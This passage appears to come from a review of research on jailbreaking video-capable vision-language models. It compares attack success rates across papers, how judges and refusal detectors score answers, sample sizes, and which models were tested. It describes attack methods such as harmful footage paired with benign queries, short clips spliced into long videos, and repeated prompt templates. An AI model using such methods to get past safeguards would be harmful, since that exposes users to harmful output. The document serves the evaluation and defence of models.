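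The gap is also much smaller for harmful queries, where the two papers report 35.2% and 26.6%. The second paper's judge receives the typed prompt and the answer but not the video. With a benign query, it may lack the context to identify "the thing in the video" and so may fail to flag a harmful answer.

A narrower definition of harm and a strong safety prompt are therefore the most likely causes, but nobody has tested them separately. Neither explains why the reported rate for hate is higher in the second paper.

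Some other figures in *Risk Awareness Injection* deserve little weight. In its tests on still images from MM-SafetyBench, the rates for four rival defences are 90%, 92%, 45% and 30% of the undefended rate in almost every category. Separate measurements would hardly ever give such constant ratios. The undefended rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B look more like real counts. Even so, 68.7% is the better estimate of how the model behaves without a safety prompt, because Liu and colleagues checked their judge against human judgements.

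### What goes into the average

Low-risk requests for legal, financial or medical advice inflate the average rates of cautious models the most, making them look less cautious than they are. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, such requests make up only 8.5% of the items but account for 56 of the 89 harmful answers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave to the 1,132 harmful queries. Without that category, Claude's rate would fall from 7.9% to 3.2% and GPT-4o's from 14.8% to 9.0%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate on benign queries would fall only from 68.7% to 67.8%.

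Other categories can lower the average success rate. In Kang and colleagues' dataset, 125 of the 1,460 requests concern government decisions, the category on which the models were safest. The rate for advice depends heavily on whether the judge classifies it as harmful. In the two papers on Video-SafetyBench, specialised advice scored 78.1% under one judge and 0% under another.

An attack's success rate depends on how many attempts are counted for each request. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026), a study of attacks with still images, reports both an ordinary attack success rate and an "ensemble" rate, which counts a request as a success if at least one of several prompt templates works. If three templates each succeed on 20% of requests, the ensemble rate can range from 20%, if all three succeed on the same requests, to 60%, if no two succeed on the same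 request.

Chen and colleagues ran SceneJail five times on three models, with the requests in a different order each time, and no model's success rate varied by more than 0.7 points. The result is stable across runs, but each run allowed up to 25 tries per request, so repeating the experiment does not make the rate comparable with rates from attacks allowed fewer tries.

Most videos in the jailbreak experiments are short and computer-generated, and the choice of generator may affect the success rate. When Kang and colleagues switched to a second generator and used 30 requests from each category, the success rate on four-clip videos with a written request rose from 50.7% to 62.8% for LLaVA-Video-7B and from 80.3% to 86.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The mix of requests also changed, so the generator may not explain the whole increase.

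Small samples add uncertainty, especially for proprietary models, which cost money to query. Wang, He and colleagues gave each proprietary model 160 requests, so a rate of 30% has a margin of error of about seven points. Many tasks in the 23-model benchmark have 50 to 100 items, so a rate near 50% could be off by 10 to 14 points.

### Refusals that help and safe answers that miss the clip

The 23-model benchmark also shows that refusal rates can be unreliable. Wang, Chen and colleagues detect refusals by searching for phrases, including everyday ones such as "please note" and "it is important to note", so a model that adds a warning to a harmful answer can be counted as having refused.

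Answers from LLaVA-OneVision-72B were probably often counted as both refusals and harmful. On 100 harmful typed requests accompanied by a blank video, 74% of its answers counted as refusals, but the judge model rated only 23% harmless. If the judge gave each answer a yes/no verdict, it rated the other 77% harmful, so at least 51% of the answers counted as both (74% + 77% − 100%).

The opposite problem appears in a task for which researchers replaced 10% to 20% of each of 100 ordinary videos with pornographic, violent or hateful footage, then scored the models' answers.

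| Model | Refusal rate | Answers judged harmless | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% | 100% | 96.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 60% | 87% | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 100% | 73.2 |
| ShareGPT4Video-8B | 2% | 100% | 66.9 |

The overall score averages the refusal rate, the share of harmless answers and a separate rating of toxic language. GPT-4o gave no harmful answers but scores lower than Gemini 1.5 Flash because it refused less often. A moderator who needs a report of the footage would not see fewer refusals as a fault.

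A model may also give a harmless answer because it never noticed the clip. ShareGPT4Video almost never refused and never gave a harmful answer. It failed to mention about 98% of the four-second clips in Cao and colleagues' experiment, so it may have described only the ordinary part of these videos too. Its harmlessness score is perfect either way. To tell whether a model was cautious or missed the clip, the experimenters would have to check whether each answer mentions the inserted footage.

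### Which models researchers have tested

Most of the evidence concerns open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which researchers can run on their own computers. Liu and colleagues tested seven proprietary models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 23-model benchmark includes five proprietary models, and even its newest, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from May 2025. The video tests by Zhang and colleagues, by D'Incà and colleagues and in *Risk Awareness Injection* covered only open models.

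The table lists the newest model from each of three developers in these experiments.

| Developer | Harmful requests with video | Recognising harmful footage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |

For Anthropic and OpenAI, the evidence on harmful requests is older than the evidence on recognition. The results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash come from attacks with written requests, so they are little evidence of how those models handle harmful footage with a benign query. Neither column covers short clips inserted into long videos. Cao and colleagues tested that attack only on open models.

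Results for older models are hard to extrapolate to newer ones, because results differ across tests on whether the newer model is safer. With benign queries, *Risk Awareness Injection* reports an attack success rate of 33.05% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 7.0% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. In Kang and colleagues' four-clip test with written requests, the rate fell only from 80.3% to 73.2%. With written requests on a white background, Chen and colleagues found that the rate rose from 11.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B to 24.9% for Qwen3-VL-32B.

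Developers' system cards, the safety documents released with new models, may also provide evidence on newer versions. Their results would be comparable with these experiments only if the cards reported video separately from text and images, and gave the judge, the threshold and the number of tries.
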